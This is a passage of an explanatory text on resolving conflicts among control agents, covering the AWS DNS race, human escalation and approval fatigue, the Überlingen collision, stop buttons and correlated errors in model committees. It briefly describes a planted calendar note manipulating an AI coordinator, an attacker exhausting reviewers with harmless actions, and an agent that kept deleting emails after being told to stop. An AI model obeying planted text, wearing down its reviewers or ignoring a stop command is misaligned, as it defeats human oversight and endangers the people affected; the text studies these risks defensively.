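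The lock had worked correctly. The delayed Enactor held it and had the authority to write, but the plan it applied, plan 110, was out of date. Numbering the locks would not have helped, because this Enactor would have had the highest number.

The outage would not have happened if the Enactor had checked the plan's age again as part of the write. AWS's DNS service can group several changes so that either all take effect or none do. The Enactors already used this feature to confirm that they still held the lock, and they could also have used it to confirm that the live plan was still older than the one they were applying. Plan 110 would then have failed, because the live plan, 145, was newer. A separate check just before the write would have made the fault less likely, but another Enactor could still have acted between the check and the write.

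The clean-up should also have checked whether a plan was in use before deleting it. If it had left the live plan in place, DynamoDB would have run on old addresses until the next update, which would probably have caused much less trouble.

Engineers sometimes need to go back to an old plan on purpose, which a rule that accepts only newer plans would block. They can still do so safely by issuing a copy of the old plan under a new number.

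The fault is hard to find by testing because it depends on rare timing. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) reproduces it in a small mathematical model. The fault appears only when the model splits an Enactor's work into three steps (receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up), which lets another Enactor act in between. AWS built such a model only after the outage. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) notes that AWS then found that the original design was sound and that later changes had introduced the fault. An analysis done only at the design stage would therefore have missed it.

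The outage also disrupted leases elsewhere in AWS. EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, uses leases to keep track of its physical machines. It relied on DynamoDB to renew them, so they gradually expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, EC2 had so many leases to re-establish that they timed out before it could finish, and it had to keep retrying. AWS engineers had to limit incoming work and restart some of the machines that managed the leases. EC2 had all its leases back at 5:28 a.m., three hours after DynamoDB recovered. A designer who chooses a lease length should therefore check how long it would take to renew every lease at once.

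### An AI model as the coordinator

A coordinating agent can be an ordinary program or an AI model. The main argument for a model is that it can handle circumstances that the designer of a fixed rule didn't foresee. Suppose smoke from a distant wildfire surrounds the building. The air-quality agent detects too much carbon dioxide and requests that the damper open to 80%, which would draw the smoke in. Under a fixed ranking, the damper would open unless the designer had thought of wildfires. A language model could read a news report about the fire and keep the damper at 10% until the air outside cleared.

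But a model that acts on what it reads can also be manipulated. Someone could add a note to the building's calendar saying that engineers are testing the smoke detectors today and everyone should ignore the alarms. If the coordinator acted on this note, the damper could stay open in a real fire. Even without an attacker, the coordinator might favor the energy agent only because its messages were more persuasive than the air-quality agent's.

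Irrelevant details can also affect the outcome. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* cites research showing that language models acting as judges are influenced by an answer's length and by where it appears in the prompt. If the coordinator listed requests in order of arrival, the damper's position could again depend on which agent sent its message last.

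Judges can also disagree widely. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* reports an example in which eight honest judges, all language models from 2025 or earlier, scored ten answers to one question. Their scores for one wrong answer ranged from 17 to 94 out of 100. The combined scores ranked the best correct answer first but put a wrong answer above two correct ones. Newer models may agree more closely, but one model may answer the same question differently on different runs, so a tester can't establish how it will behave by trying each case once, the way one can with the ranked arbiter's 108 cases.

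An AI coordinator is therefore most suitable when all its options are safe. On an ordinary day, it could choose between damper settings of 10% and 80%, while a separate circuit closes the damper in a fire. At worst, the coordinator would waste heat or leave the air stale. Like any arbiter, it is also a single point of failure. Some designers will prefer to give the final decision to a person.

### Taking the model out of the decision

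The shared-memory arbiter described earlier, from *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, uses no model. It compares entries by a fixed formula that ignores agents' stated confidence, and it may decline to choose. It also freezes an entry that keeps switching between values, so an agent can't win by repeating an unsupported claim.

The arbiter's rule was deterministic, so when the designers replayed the same operations one after another, it reached the same result every time. This lets an investigator reconstruct any decision. When agents sent the operations at the same time, the order in which messages reached the arbiter varied, and the result matched in 30% of runs for one set of operations and in none for two others. No data was lost, but which of two competing entries counted as current depended on timing.

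In a test with 495 questions, the arbiter wrongly replaced a correct answer 4 times, compared with 54 times for a last-write-wins rule. But it left more disputes unresolved, deciding only 102 of the questions, compared with 443 for last-write-wins.

The designers suggest weighing the harm of a wrong replacement against the harm of leaving a dispute open. In this test, the arbiter avoided 50 wrong replacements but left 341 more disputes unresolved, so it was the better choice only if a wrong replacement was more than about seven times as harmful as an unresolved dispute. In the larger synthetic test mentioned earlier, the threshold was about 2.6 times. A medical record would probably meet either threshold, since a wrong entry can injure a patient and a doctor can look into an unresolved one, but an adviser that has to answer at once might not.

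### When the leader is faulty or mediocre

In some of the voting systems mentioned earlier, a leader only proposes an answer, which the other language models accept or reject. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* measures the disadvantages of this arrangement by comparing it with a leaderless method, in which judges score every model's answer and choose the best.

In the worst case, when one faulty leader followed another, the delay grew almost in proportion to the number of faulty leaders. Without a leader, the delay stayed at about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were faulty, which is more than seven times as long as the damper has in a fire.

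A mediocre leader makes the group less accurate. Suppose seven agents each have an answer, and each votes for the leader's answer if it is at least as good as its own. If the leader has the fourth-best answer, it gets its own vote and the votes of the three agents with worse answers. Those four votes are a majority, so the group adopts the leader's answer without considering the three better ones.

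On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, the group was right 50 times when the leader's answer needed a majority to pass and 64 times when it needed two-thirds. Choosing the answer with the best score was right 71 times. The experimenters assumed that the leader always had the worst answer that could still win the vote, rather than measuring how good real leaders were, so a leader picked at random would usually do better. Requiring two-thirds instead of a majority blocks some weak answers, but more proposals fail and the group has to start again with another leader.

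## Sending the dispute to a person

Every rule so far leaves some disputes open, such as tied votes. Under escalation, the arbiter sends them to a person, and the designer has to settle five things beforehand:

1. which disputes go to a person
2. what the actuator does in the meantime
3. what the person sees
4. how long the arbiter waits
5. what the actuator does if no answer comes.

Suppose the damper's designer can't say in advance whether fresh air or heat matters more on a freezing day, and leaves that choice to the building manager. The arbiter sends the dispute to the manager once the energy agent's command to open the damper 10% and the air-quality agent's command to open it 80% have conflicted for a minute. It holds the damper at 10% while it waits, since the air takes at least ten minutes to go stale. The manager sees how many people are in the room, the carbon dioxide level, the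 outdoor temperature and the time left to answer, and can choose any position. If ten minutes pass without an answer, the arbiter opens the damper to 80%, because stale air in a full room is worse than lost heat. A smoke command still closes the damper at any point, without approval.

A system can also send a dispute to a person after a set number of disagreements. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an automatic check that blocks risky actions. According to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent goes back to asking its user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

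### When the answer comes too late

If the manager usually replies in two minutes, a dispute about stale air leaves eight minutes to spare, but in a fire the reply would come 90 seconds after the 30-second deadline.

Suppose the designer had sent the dispute between the smoke agent's 0% and the air-quality agent's 80% to the manager. If the damper stays where it is until the manager answers, it will be 80% open for two minutes of the fire, even if the answer is right. Closing the damper during the wait would protect the room even if the manager never answers. When the deadline is shorter than the human response time, the outcome therefore depends on the default action the designer chose in advance.

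Even a quicker manager might not answer in time, because the wait for the smoke agent's message and the fast motor's closing time can leave less than seven seconds to read the question, think and reply. Diagnosis can take much longer than a reply. In the 2025 Amazon outage, engineers needed 50 minutes to find the source before they could begin repairs by hand.

Software agents also need a default because they often run when nobody is watching. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes unattended runs of Claude Code in which the program blocks any action that needs approval unless the user has allowed it in advance.

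A late answer can also do harm. If the arbiter sends the manager a question about stale air at 14:00, smoke arrives at 14:01 and the manager replies "80%" at 14:02, the reply is sensible for stale air but dangerous now that there is smoke. The manager's answer should settle only the dispute in the question and rank below a smoke command.

### How many disputes one person can settle

Suppose the manager looks after many dampers, which together produce 30 disputes an hour, and each dispute takes three minutes to settle. The manager can settle only 20 an hour, so the queue grows by ten an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 80 disputes are waiting, and a new one would wait four hours.

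Cutting the load by a third, to 20 disputes an hour, is not enough, because disputes arrive irregularly and a manager with no spare time can never catch up after a busy spell. If one person can settle *μ* disputes an hour and receives *λ*, the average time from question to answer is 1/(*μ* − *λ*) hours. The share of answers that take longer than *t* hours is *e* to the power −(*μ* − *λ*)*t*. These formulas assume that disputes arrive at random and that some take much longer than three minutes to settle while many take less. The last two rows of the table use the corresponding formulas for a shared queue.

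| People | Disputes an hour | Average time to an answer | Answers after the ten-minute deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |
| 1 | 15 | 12 minutes | 43% |
| 1 | 10 | 6 minutes | 19% |
| 1 | 6 | 4.3 minutes | 10% |
| 2 | 30 | 6.9 minutes | 23% |
| 3 | 30 | 3.5 minutes | 5% |

If the default action is allowed to decide at most one dispute in ten, the designer must either narrow the trigger so that it sends 6 disputes an hour to a person instead of 30, or hire three people. Two people would keep up with the work, but almost a quarter of their answers would come too late.

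An arbiter can avoid many escalations by asking about each disagreement only once. The damper's agents renew their messages every 20 seconds, so an arbiter that escalated every conflicting pair would send the manager 180 questions an hour about one disagreement.

Letting people write standing rules is of limited help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The number of questions fell only from 18 to about 11, and Yan found no reliable saving in total time once the time spent setting the rules was included.

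### How well people decide

The table assumes that the manager's last answer of the day is as good as the first. People who only supervise automation tend to lose track of what it is doing, so when they have to step in, they must first work out what has happened. Human-factors researchers call such operators out of the loop. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) draws on this research and adds a difficulty specific to AI agents, which is that the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. A manager asked to approve switching off a smart plug can't tell from the request that the security camera is plugged into it.

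*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned approval off or let everything through. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some of these commands were long and cryptic, but a short command could be just as uninformative if it ran a script that contained the harmful part.

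Frequent requests also cause approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. In Anthropic's August 2026 figures, users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the percentage alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, which suggests that people look more closely at a proposal that sets out a whole course of action.

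A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work with the agent, and during each session replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so combining their refusals with the check would have raised the share of commands stopped by about half a percentage point.

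Anthropic was arguing for the automatic check when it published these results, and the testers may have been less careful because none of their own files were at stake. Yan's participants did much better. Those who reviewed each action separately stopped about 60% of the actions that went beyond the request, slightly more than an automatic reviewer did. But they made only 18 decisions, and supervising the agent was their whole task. Participants with standing rules stopped only about 40%, and most of the excess actions went ahead because the participant approved them when a rule required asking.

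*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how a reviewer's fatigue could affect the choice of when to escalate. The simulation used 125 actions by programming agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. An automatic guard gave each action a risk score and escalated those above a threshold. In one version, the simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the guard escalated everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When it escalated 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, because the reviewer was less tired.

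The conclusion that there is a best level follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed and did not measure. Anthropic's test supports the curve's downward slope, but its testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start, so a real reviewer may perform worse than the simulated one throughout.

An attacker can also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. With a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions, the tired reviewer approved the malicious one 40% of the time. With a guard that escalated 26%, the attack needed about 100 harmless actions to work. A faulty agent could tire out the building manager in the same way, so the arbiter should limit how many disputes each agent can escalate and raise an alarm when one reaches its limit.

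These results favour asking a person rarely, and asking about consequences. For the damper, the question should be "Should this full room get fresh air, at the cost of heat?" rather than "Approve 80%?" The arbiter should build the question from its own sensor readings and show any explanation from the agents separately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to mislead reviewers. It also describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a person, who can change its details as well as accept or reject it.

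A designer should check whether human review still works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. It also proposes rotating reviewers between tasks and not letting people review work whose approval benefits them. Past approvals are a poor guide to what people want. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews under time pressure, so an arbiter that learned its rules from their answers could reproduce approvals they gave without careful thought.

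### The Überlingen collision

The 2002 mid-air collision mentioned earlier, between a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet, happened near Überlingen on the night of 1 July and killed all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft and advises the crew to climb or descend. When both aircraft have it, the two systems coordinate so that one advises a climb and the other a descent. The times below are from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator.

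| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The air traffic controller instructs the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev begins to descend; TCAS advises it to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't notice the message |
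| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide while both are descending |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising them to climb, and the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The BFU found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory.

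The controller was poorly placed to settle the dispute. A colleague had gone to rest, leaving him with two workstations and two radar screens, and in the last five minutes he was paying more attention to a third aircraft. The visual collision warning on his screen was off for maintenance, and he did not know this. A controller in Karlsruhe received an automatic warning two minutes before the collision and tried to telephone him but could not get through. TCAS could not automatically show him its advice, so he repeated his instruction without knowing that it contradicted what TCAS had advised.

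The danger was known before the Überlingen collision. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, describes a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, when a trainee controller's instruction contradicted TCAS. The European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol was preparing a bulletin about a similar event when the collision happened. In that bulletin, *ACAS Bulletin 1*, Law (2002) urged all crews to follow TCAS advice.

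Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS advice even if a controller gives a contrary instruction before, during or after it, unless following the advice would be too dangerous. In 2004 the BFU added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advice. The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, now contain the same rule.

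The rule gives a machine precedence over people only in limited circumstances. Air traffic controllers direct the aircraft until TCAS issues its advice, and the pilot can still refuse advice that would endanger the aircraft. TCAS takes precedence for the half-minute or so that its advice lasts because it has coordinated the two aircraft's movements, and an instruction to only one of them can undo that coordination even if it sounds correct. The designer of the damper should likewise decide beforehand when a person's command prevails, and tell everyone who can send one. The arbiter should also show the manager what it has already done, such as closing the damper because of smoke.

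### A stop command that outranks every agent

People are poor at judging a long series of requests, but there is a good case for giving them a single stop command that every agent must obey. The person doesn't need to know which agent is right to use it. It also covers faults that the designer didn't foresee, and people use it too rarely to develop approval fatigue.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat AI models like employees with access to important systems, who may make mistakes or be compromised without being malicious. He wants an authorised person to be able to pause or shut down any model mid-task, and compares this to an emergency brake. Microsoft took a related position a month earlier in a draft code for its own models, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Revell (2026), in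 *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page draft centres on human control and is meant to guide model development from 2027. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026).

A stop button should work even if the model doesn't cooperate, though training a model to accept shutdown is still useful. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming and continued after she told it to stop. Her command was only another message for the model to interpret. Nadella argues that the controls on a model's access and actions must be outside the model. For the damper, the stop button should connect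 to the arbiter, which then ignores the agents' commands. For an agent that works with email, the button should cut off its access to the mailbox.

A stop button works only if someone presses it in time. A person who takes two minutes to notice a fault can't prevent harm that the fault causes within 30 seconds, so the button can only supplement automatic protection.

### When stopping is dangerous

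Some processes need continuous control, and stopping them suddenly can be worse than the fault. An aircraft in flight still has to be flown after its autopilot switches off. In the chemical reactor described earlier, a stop that closed both valves would cut off the cooling water while the catalyst already in the reactor might still be producing heat. An agent moving customer records to a new database could lose them if it stopped after deleting the old copies but before saving the new ones.

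The objection is sound if "stop" means cutting the power or freezing everything in place. It loses most of its force if "stop" means a defined handover, which takes control away from the agents and gives it to something simpler. Since no single state is safe for all equipment, the designer has to specify the handover for each process:

1. The arbiter refuses all new commands from the agents.
2. A simple, well-tested controller takes over and brings the process to a chosen state in a fixed order. In the reactor, it closes the catalyst valve first and keeps the water running until the reactor has cooled.
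3. The person receives a list of what was in progress, including any action whose result is unknown.
4. The agents regain control only when a person restores it.

The simple controller could hold the damper 40% open and close it if the smoke detector wired to the damper's motor goes off. If someone presses the button because the energy agent is misbehaving, the room keeps its fire protection. The button therefore outranks every agent, including the smoke agent, but not the wired detector. This is compatible with the Überlingen rule because pressing the button removes the agents' commands without adding one that could contradict the protection.

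Software often has no simple controller that could finish the work, but the designer can divide the work into steps that are safe to stop between. An agent moving customer records could copy each record, check the copy and only then delete the original. Stopping at any point would leave at worst a duplicate. A payment can't be divided this way or reversed once sent, so it needs approval before the agent sends it.

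## Finding the single points of failure

A single point of failure is a component whose fault alone makes the whole system fail. An arbiter that every command passes through is an obvious candidate. Others, such as the company whose language model all the agents use, are easy to miss because they aren't on the control diagram.

### Failing each component in turn

A designer can look for single points of failure on paper:

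1. List everything a command depends on: each agent, the arbiter, the communication link, the shared data, the model provider and any person who settles disputes.
2. Suppose that one of these falls silent while the rest keep working, and trace what reaches the actuator.
3. Suppose instead that it stays active but issues wrong commands or wrong data, and trace the result again.
4. Record whether a wrong command reaches the actuator in each case, then move to the next component.

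Silence and wrong commands need separate entries because a defence against one may not work against the other. The damper's default action protects the building if the arbiter crashes, but not if the arbiter keeps sending a wrong command of 80%.

The hardest case for the damper is a fire, when any command except 0% is wrong. The table below tests a plain form of each rule. In all five, messages expire, the fast motor closes the damper when no command arrives, every agent uses the same provider's model, and every agent reads the same smoke data. The arrangements are:

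- **Fixed priority:** the smoke agent ranks first.
- **Layering:** the air-quality agent, which also reads the smoke data, overrides the smoke agent below it. The smoke agent repeats its command every second in a fire.
- **Voting:** two of three smoke agents must vote to close the damper.
- **Designated authority:** three copies of one agent read the smoke data, and one of them leads.
- **Escalation:** the building manager settles disputes between the smoke and air-quality agents, and the damper stays shut until the manager answers.

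Each cell shows whether a wrong command reaches the damper, first if the component stops transmitting and then if it sends wrong commands or data.

| Component that fails | Fixed priority | Layering | Voting | Designated authority | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, at worst | Yes / Yes | No / Yes | No / No | No / Yes | Yes / Yes |
| Arbiter (or leader) | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes |
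| Link to the damper | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes |
| Shared smoke data | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |
| Model provider | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes |
| Person | Not involved | Not involved | Not involved | Not involved | No / Yes |

Only voting tolerates wrong commands from any single agent. Under fixed priority, if the smoke agent crashes, the air-quality agent's 80% command prevails unless the arbiter treats the missing message as a command to close. Under escalation, if the smoke agent crashes or wrongly reports no smoke, there is no dispute, so nobody consults the manager.

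The choice of rule doesn't affect whether the arbiter, the link, the data or the provider is a single point of failure. Three voters protect the damper from a fault in one of them, but not from a fault in something all three use.

The shared data can cause harm even when it stops arriving. If the detector feed stops and the agents keep using the last reading, they go on reporting no smoke, and the arbiter still receives normal messages on time. Each message should therefore include the time of the reading it is based on, so that the arbiter can treat an old reading as missing.

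A smoke detector wired directly to the motor, the remedy from the layered design, changes every "Yes" in the table to "No" because it uses none of the listed components. The detector then needs its own row. If it raises a false alarm, the damper closes needlessly. If it fails silently, the failure has no effect until something else fails too, so someone has to test it regularly.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

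The table assumes that when one agent fails, the others still work. Suppose each of three smoke agents fails in 1% of fires and two must work for the damper to close. If the failures are independent, the damper fails to close in about 0.03% of fires, by the earlier 2-of-3 calculation.

Now suppose a tenth of each agent's failures have a cause that affects all three at once. Each agent then fails separately in 0.9% of fires, and all three fail together in 0.1%. The arbiter also fails to close the damper in 0.1% of fires.

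| Source of failure | Share of fires |
|---|---|
| Two or three agents fail separately | 0.024% |
| A shared cause defeats all three agents | 0.1% |
| The arbiter fails | 0.1% |
| Total | about 0.22% |

The total would be about 0.12% without the arbiter, four times the figure for independent agents. With the arbiter included, the arrangement is only about four and a half times as reliable as one agent. The shared cause and the arbiter together account for nearly 90% of the failures.

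Adding two more smoke agents and requiring three votes out of five would cut the separate failures to below 0.001%, but the total would fall only to 0.20%. Halving the shared failures would reduce the total about twice as much as eliminating the separate ones.

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, explain why the shared-failure term has such a large effect on the total failure rate. The chance of separate failures is a product of small numbers, whereas the chance of a shared failure is added to the total directly. Shared failures are also hard to rule out by testing. In one of their examples, each version of a program fails once in 10,000 hours and shared failures occur once in 100,000 hours, so a year of testing would probably reveal no shared failure. Someone who then assumed that the versions failed independently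 would calculate a failure rate of 3 in 100 million per hour, when the true rate was more than 300 times higher.

Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove the independence of failures but can't establish it for extremely reliable software. AI agents make mistakes much more often than flight software does, so their shared mistakes are easier to measure.

### Programs written separately

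Doubts about independence go back to an experiment on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter follows the majority. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1985, published in a journal in 1986) obtained 27 versions of one program from two universities and ran a million tests on them. The programs were individually very reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.0007 per test according to Butler and Finelli. But more than one program failed on the same test substantially more often than would be expected if their failures were independent.

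In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification and kept 48 programs that passed an initial screening, written by five agent systems in three programming languages. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

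Many of the programs contained the same geometry error. They had to check whether three points could fit inside a circle of a given size. The faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is much larger than needed to contain them. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

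Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and the other two members of a group could usually outvote it. About 68% of the possible groups never failed. The rest failed about 416 times each, slightly more than the average of 406 for the other faulty programs on their own. Voting removed mistakes that only one member made but did almost nothing about those that two members shared.

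### Committees of language models

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured shared mistakes in judgement. They asked 28 language models to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The correct verdicts were known. Each model judged each item four times, giving 174,384 votes.

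Asking one model repeatedly barely helped. The median correlation between its repeated votes was 1.00, compared with a correlation of about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families (series from different developers). Taking the majority of three votes from one model reduced the average loss, which combines both kinds of mistake, by only 0.001. The average loss under majority voting in the main analysis was about 0.6.

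These are latent correlations, meaning correlations between the hidden scores behind the votes. In Li and Hai's model, a voter's score on a case is √*ρ* *W* + √(1 − *ρ*) *ε*, where *ρ* is the correlation, *W* affects every voter, as a misleading feature of the case would, and *ε* is the voter's own variation. Both *W* and *ε* are standard normal. The voter makes a mistake if the score exceeds Φ⁻¹(*p*), a cutoff chosen so that the voter is right with probability *p*. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative standard normal distribution, Φ.

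With an unlimited number of voters, the individual variations cancel out. The majority is then wrong whenever √*ρ* *W* alone exceeds the cutoff, which has probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*).

If each voter is right 80% of the time and *ρ* is 0.6, then Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.842 and √0.6 is 0.775. Their ratio is 1.087, and Φ(−1.087) is about 13.9%.

| Voters, each right 80% of the time | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|
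| One voter | 20% |
| Three voters that always err together | 20% |
| Three voters with a correlation of 0.6 | 17.0% |
| Unlimited voters with a correlation of 0.6 | 13.9% |
| Three independent voters | 10.4% |

An unlimited number of correlated voters therefore does worse than three independent ones. The formula assumes that all voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, which real models aren't. The middle 90% of the correlations between families ranged from 0.24 to 0.85, which would put the remaining error between 4% and 18%.

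Adding models to real committees also brought limited gains in tests. When Li and Hai increased the number of models from 3 to 25, the loss fell by about 21% for factual claims, 13% for programs and 11% for misconceptions. It rose slightly for mathematics, where many of the small models did little better than chance.

### How many independent voters a committee is worth

Another way to express the problem is the effective number of voters, the number of independent voters that would provide as much information as the committee does. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates it as

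*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the number of voters and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 when judging whether one sentence follows from another, so they were worth about 2.2 independent voters. Even an unlimited number of voters with that correlation would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

Kohli's *r* is an ordinary correlation between right and wrong answers. Li and Hai's 0.6 is a latent correlation, so putting it into this formula would be a mistake. For voters who are right 80% of the time, it corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.37. The two studies therefore agree closely, although they used different models and tasks.

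When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed. But even on the items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent voters. By the same formula, ten people were equivalent to between four and six.

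Other studies also found far fewer effective voters than models. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels on products for sale online. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, studied 17 models that answer questions about images, using a different formula for the effective number of voters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined a panel of ten open-weight judges. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily advice on US stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

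| Measurement | Voters | Effective voters | Correlation within a family | Correlation between families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 2.2 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 2.6 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Bugaud | 17 | 2.9 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 3.5 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Zhang | 3 | 1.03 | Not applicable | 0.96 |

Zhang's result is an extreme case. When all three models gave advice on the same stock, their advice was almost always "buy", so all three were wrong when its price fell. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for independent voters of the same accuracy. Smoke agents could behave similarly if they all strongly tended to report no smoke.

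### Different models and different inputs

The evidence for using models from different families as a remedy is mixed. In *SynthAVE* and Bugaud's study, models from the same family shared more errors than those from different families. *SynthAVE* also found that adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt, and its panel did better than any single member.

Li and Hai found no reliable difference between the two kinds of pair after allowing for the task and the models' ability. In Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Taking only the best model from each family reduced the effective number from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same difficult items. The panel also did not perform meaningfully better than its best member, though a designer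 needs test cases with known answers to identify that member.

Using models from different families is worth trying when it costs little extra, but a different brand name is not evidence that the models fail independently. The designer should measure how often the chosen models fail together on the actual task. If the correlation in Kohli's panel fell from 0.39 to 0.20, its nine models would be worth about 3.5 independent voters instead of 2.2.

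Bugaud also tried voting within each family and then among the families, so that a large family couldn't dominate. On 2.5% of the questions in one test, the best model was right but the ordinary weighted vote was always wrong. The two-stage vote got 26% of these right, but it lost 1.5 percentage points on a much larger group of easy questions, which roughly cancelled out the gain. Giving more weight to the stronger families produced a small overall improvement.

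Changing how the models work is less promising. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference in Kohli's tests, and asking the models to reason step by step raised their correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. By contrast, Li and Hai found that open-weight models tended to share fewer errors when they reasoned first, but they found no clear change for the eight leading commercial models.

Different inputs may help more than different models, but none of these studies tested this, because the voters always judged the same material. The case for separate inputs is strongest for physical faults. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that hardware fails independently when it has separate housings and power supplies and is electrically isolated. Three smoke agents with separate detectors would survive one broken detector. But because they share a model, they might all still mistake steam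 for smoke, or miss a kind of smoke that the model doesn't recognise.

### A check that does not use AI

A more promising remedy is a check that fails for different reasons. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that when such a check accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right equal the original odds multiplied by the chance that the check passes a right answer and divided by the chance that it passes a wrong one. This formula requires the check's mistakes to be independent of the agent's.

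Suppose an agent sends the right damper command 80% of the time, so the odds are 4 to 1. An ordinary program checks each command against a separate smoke detector and a heat sensor. It passes 95% of right commands and 10% of wrong ones, which multiplies the odds by 9.5. The odds that an accepted command is right are then 38 to 1, or 97.4%.

Out of 100 commands, 76 right ones and 2 wrong ones pass, and the default action replaces the other 22. These replacements are a drawback, and they make the comparison with voting imperfect because a committee with an odd number of voters always decides between two options. Even so, the unlimited committee described earlier was right only 86.1% of the time.

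The result depends on keeping the check separate from the agent. If one detector causes half of the agent's 20 wrong commands, a check that reads the same detector will probably pass all ten of those, even if the check itself uses no AI. It will also pass one of the other ten, so 11 wrong commands get through with the 76 right ones, and only 87.4% of the accepted commands are right.

This remedy also needs something definite to check. A smoke detector can show that a claim of no smoke is false, and a test suite can catch a faulty program, but no simple instrument can detect bad advice in a polite email.

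### Choosing the threshold by cost

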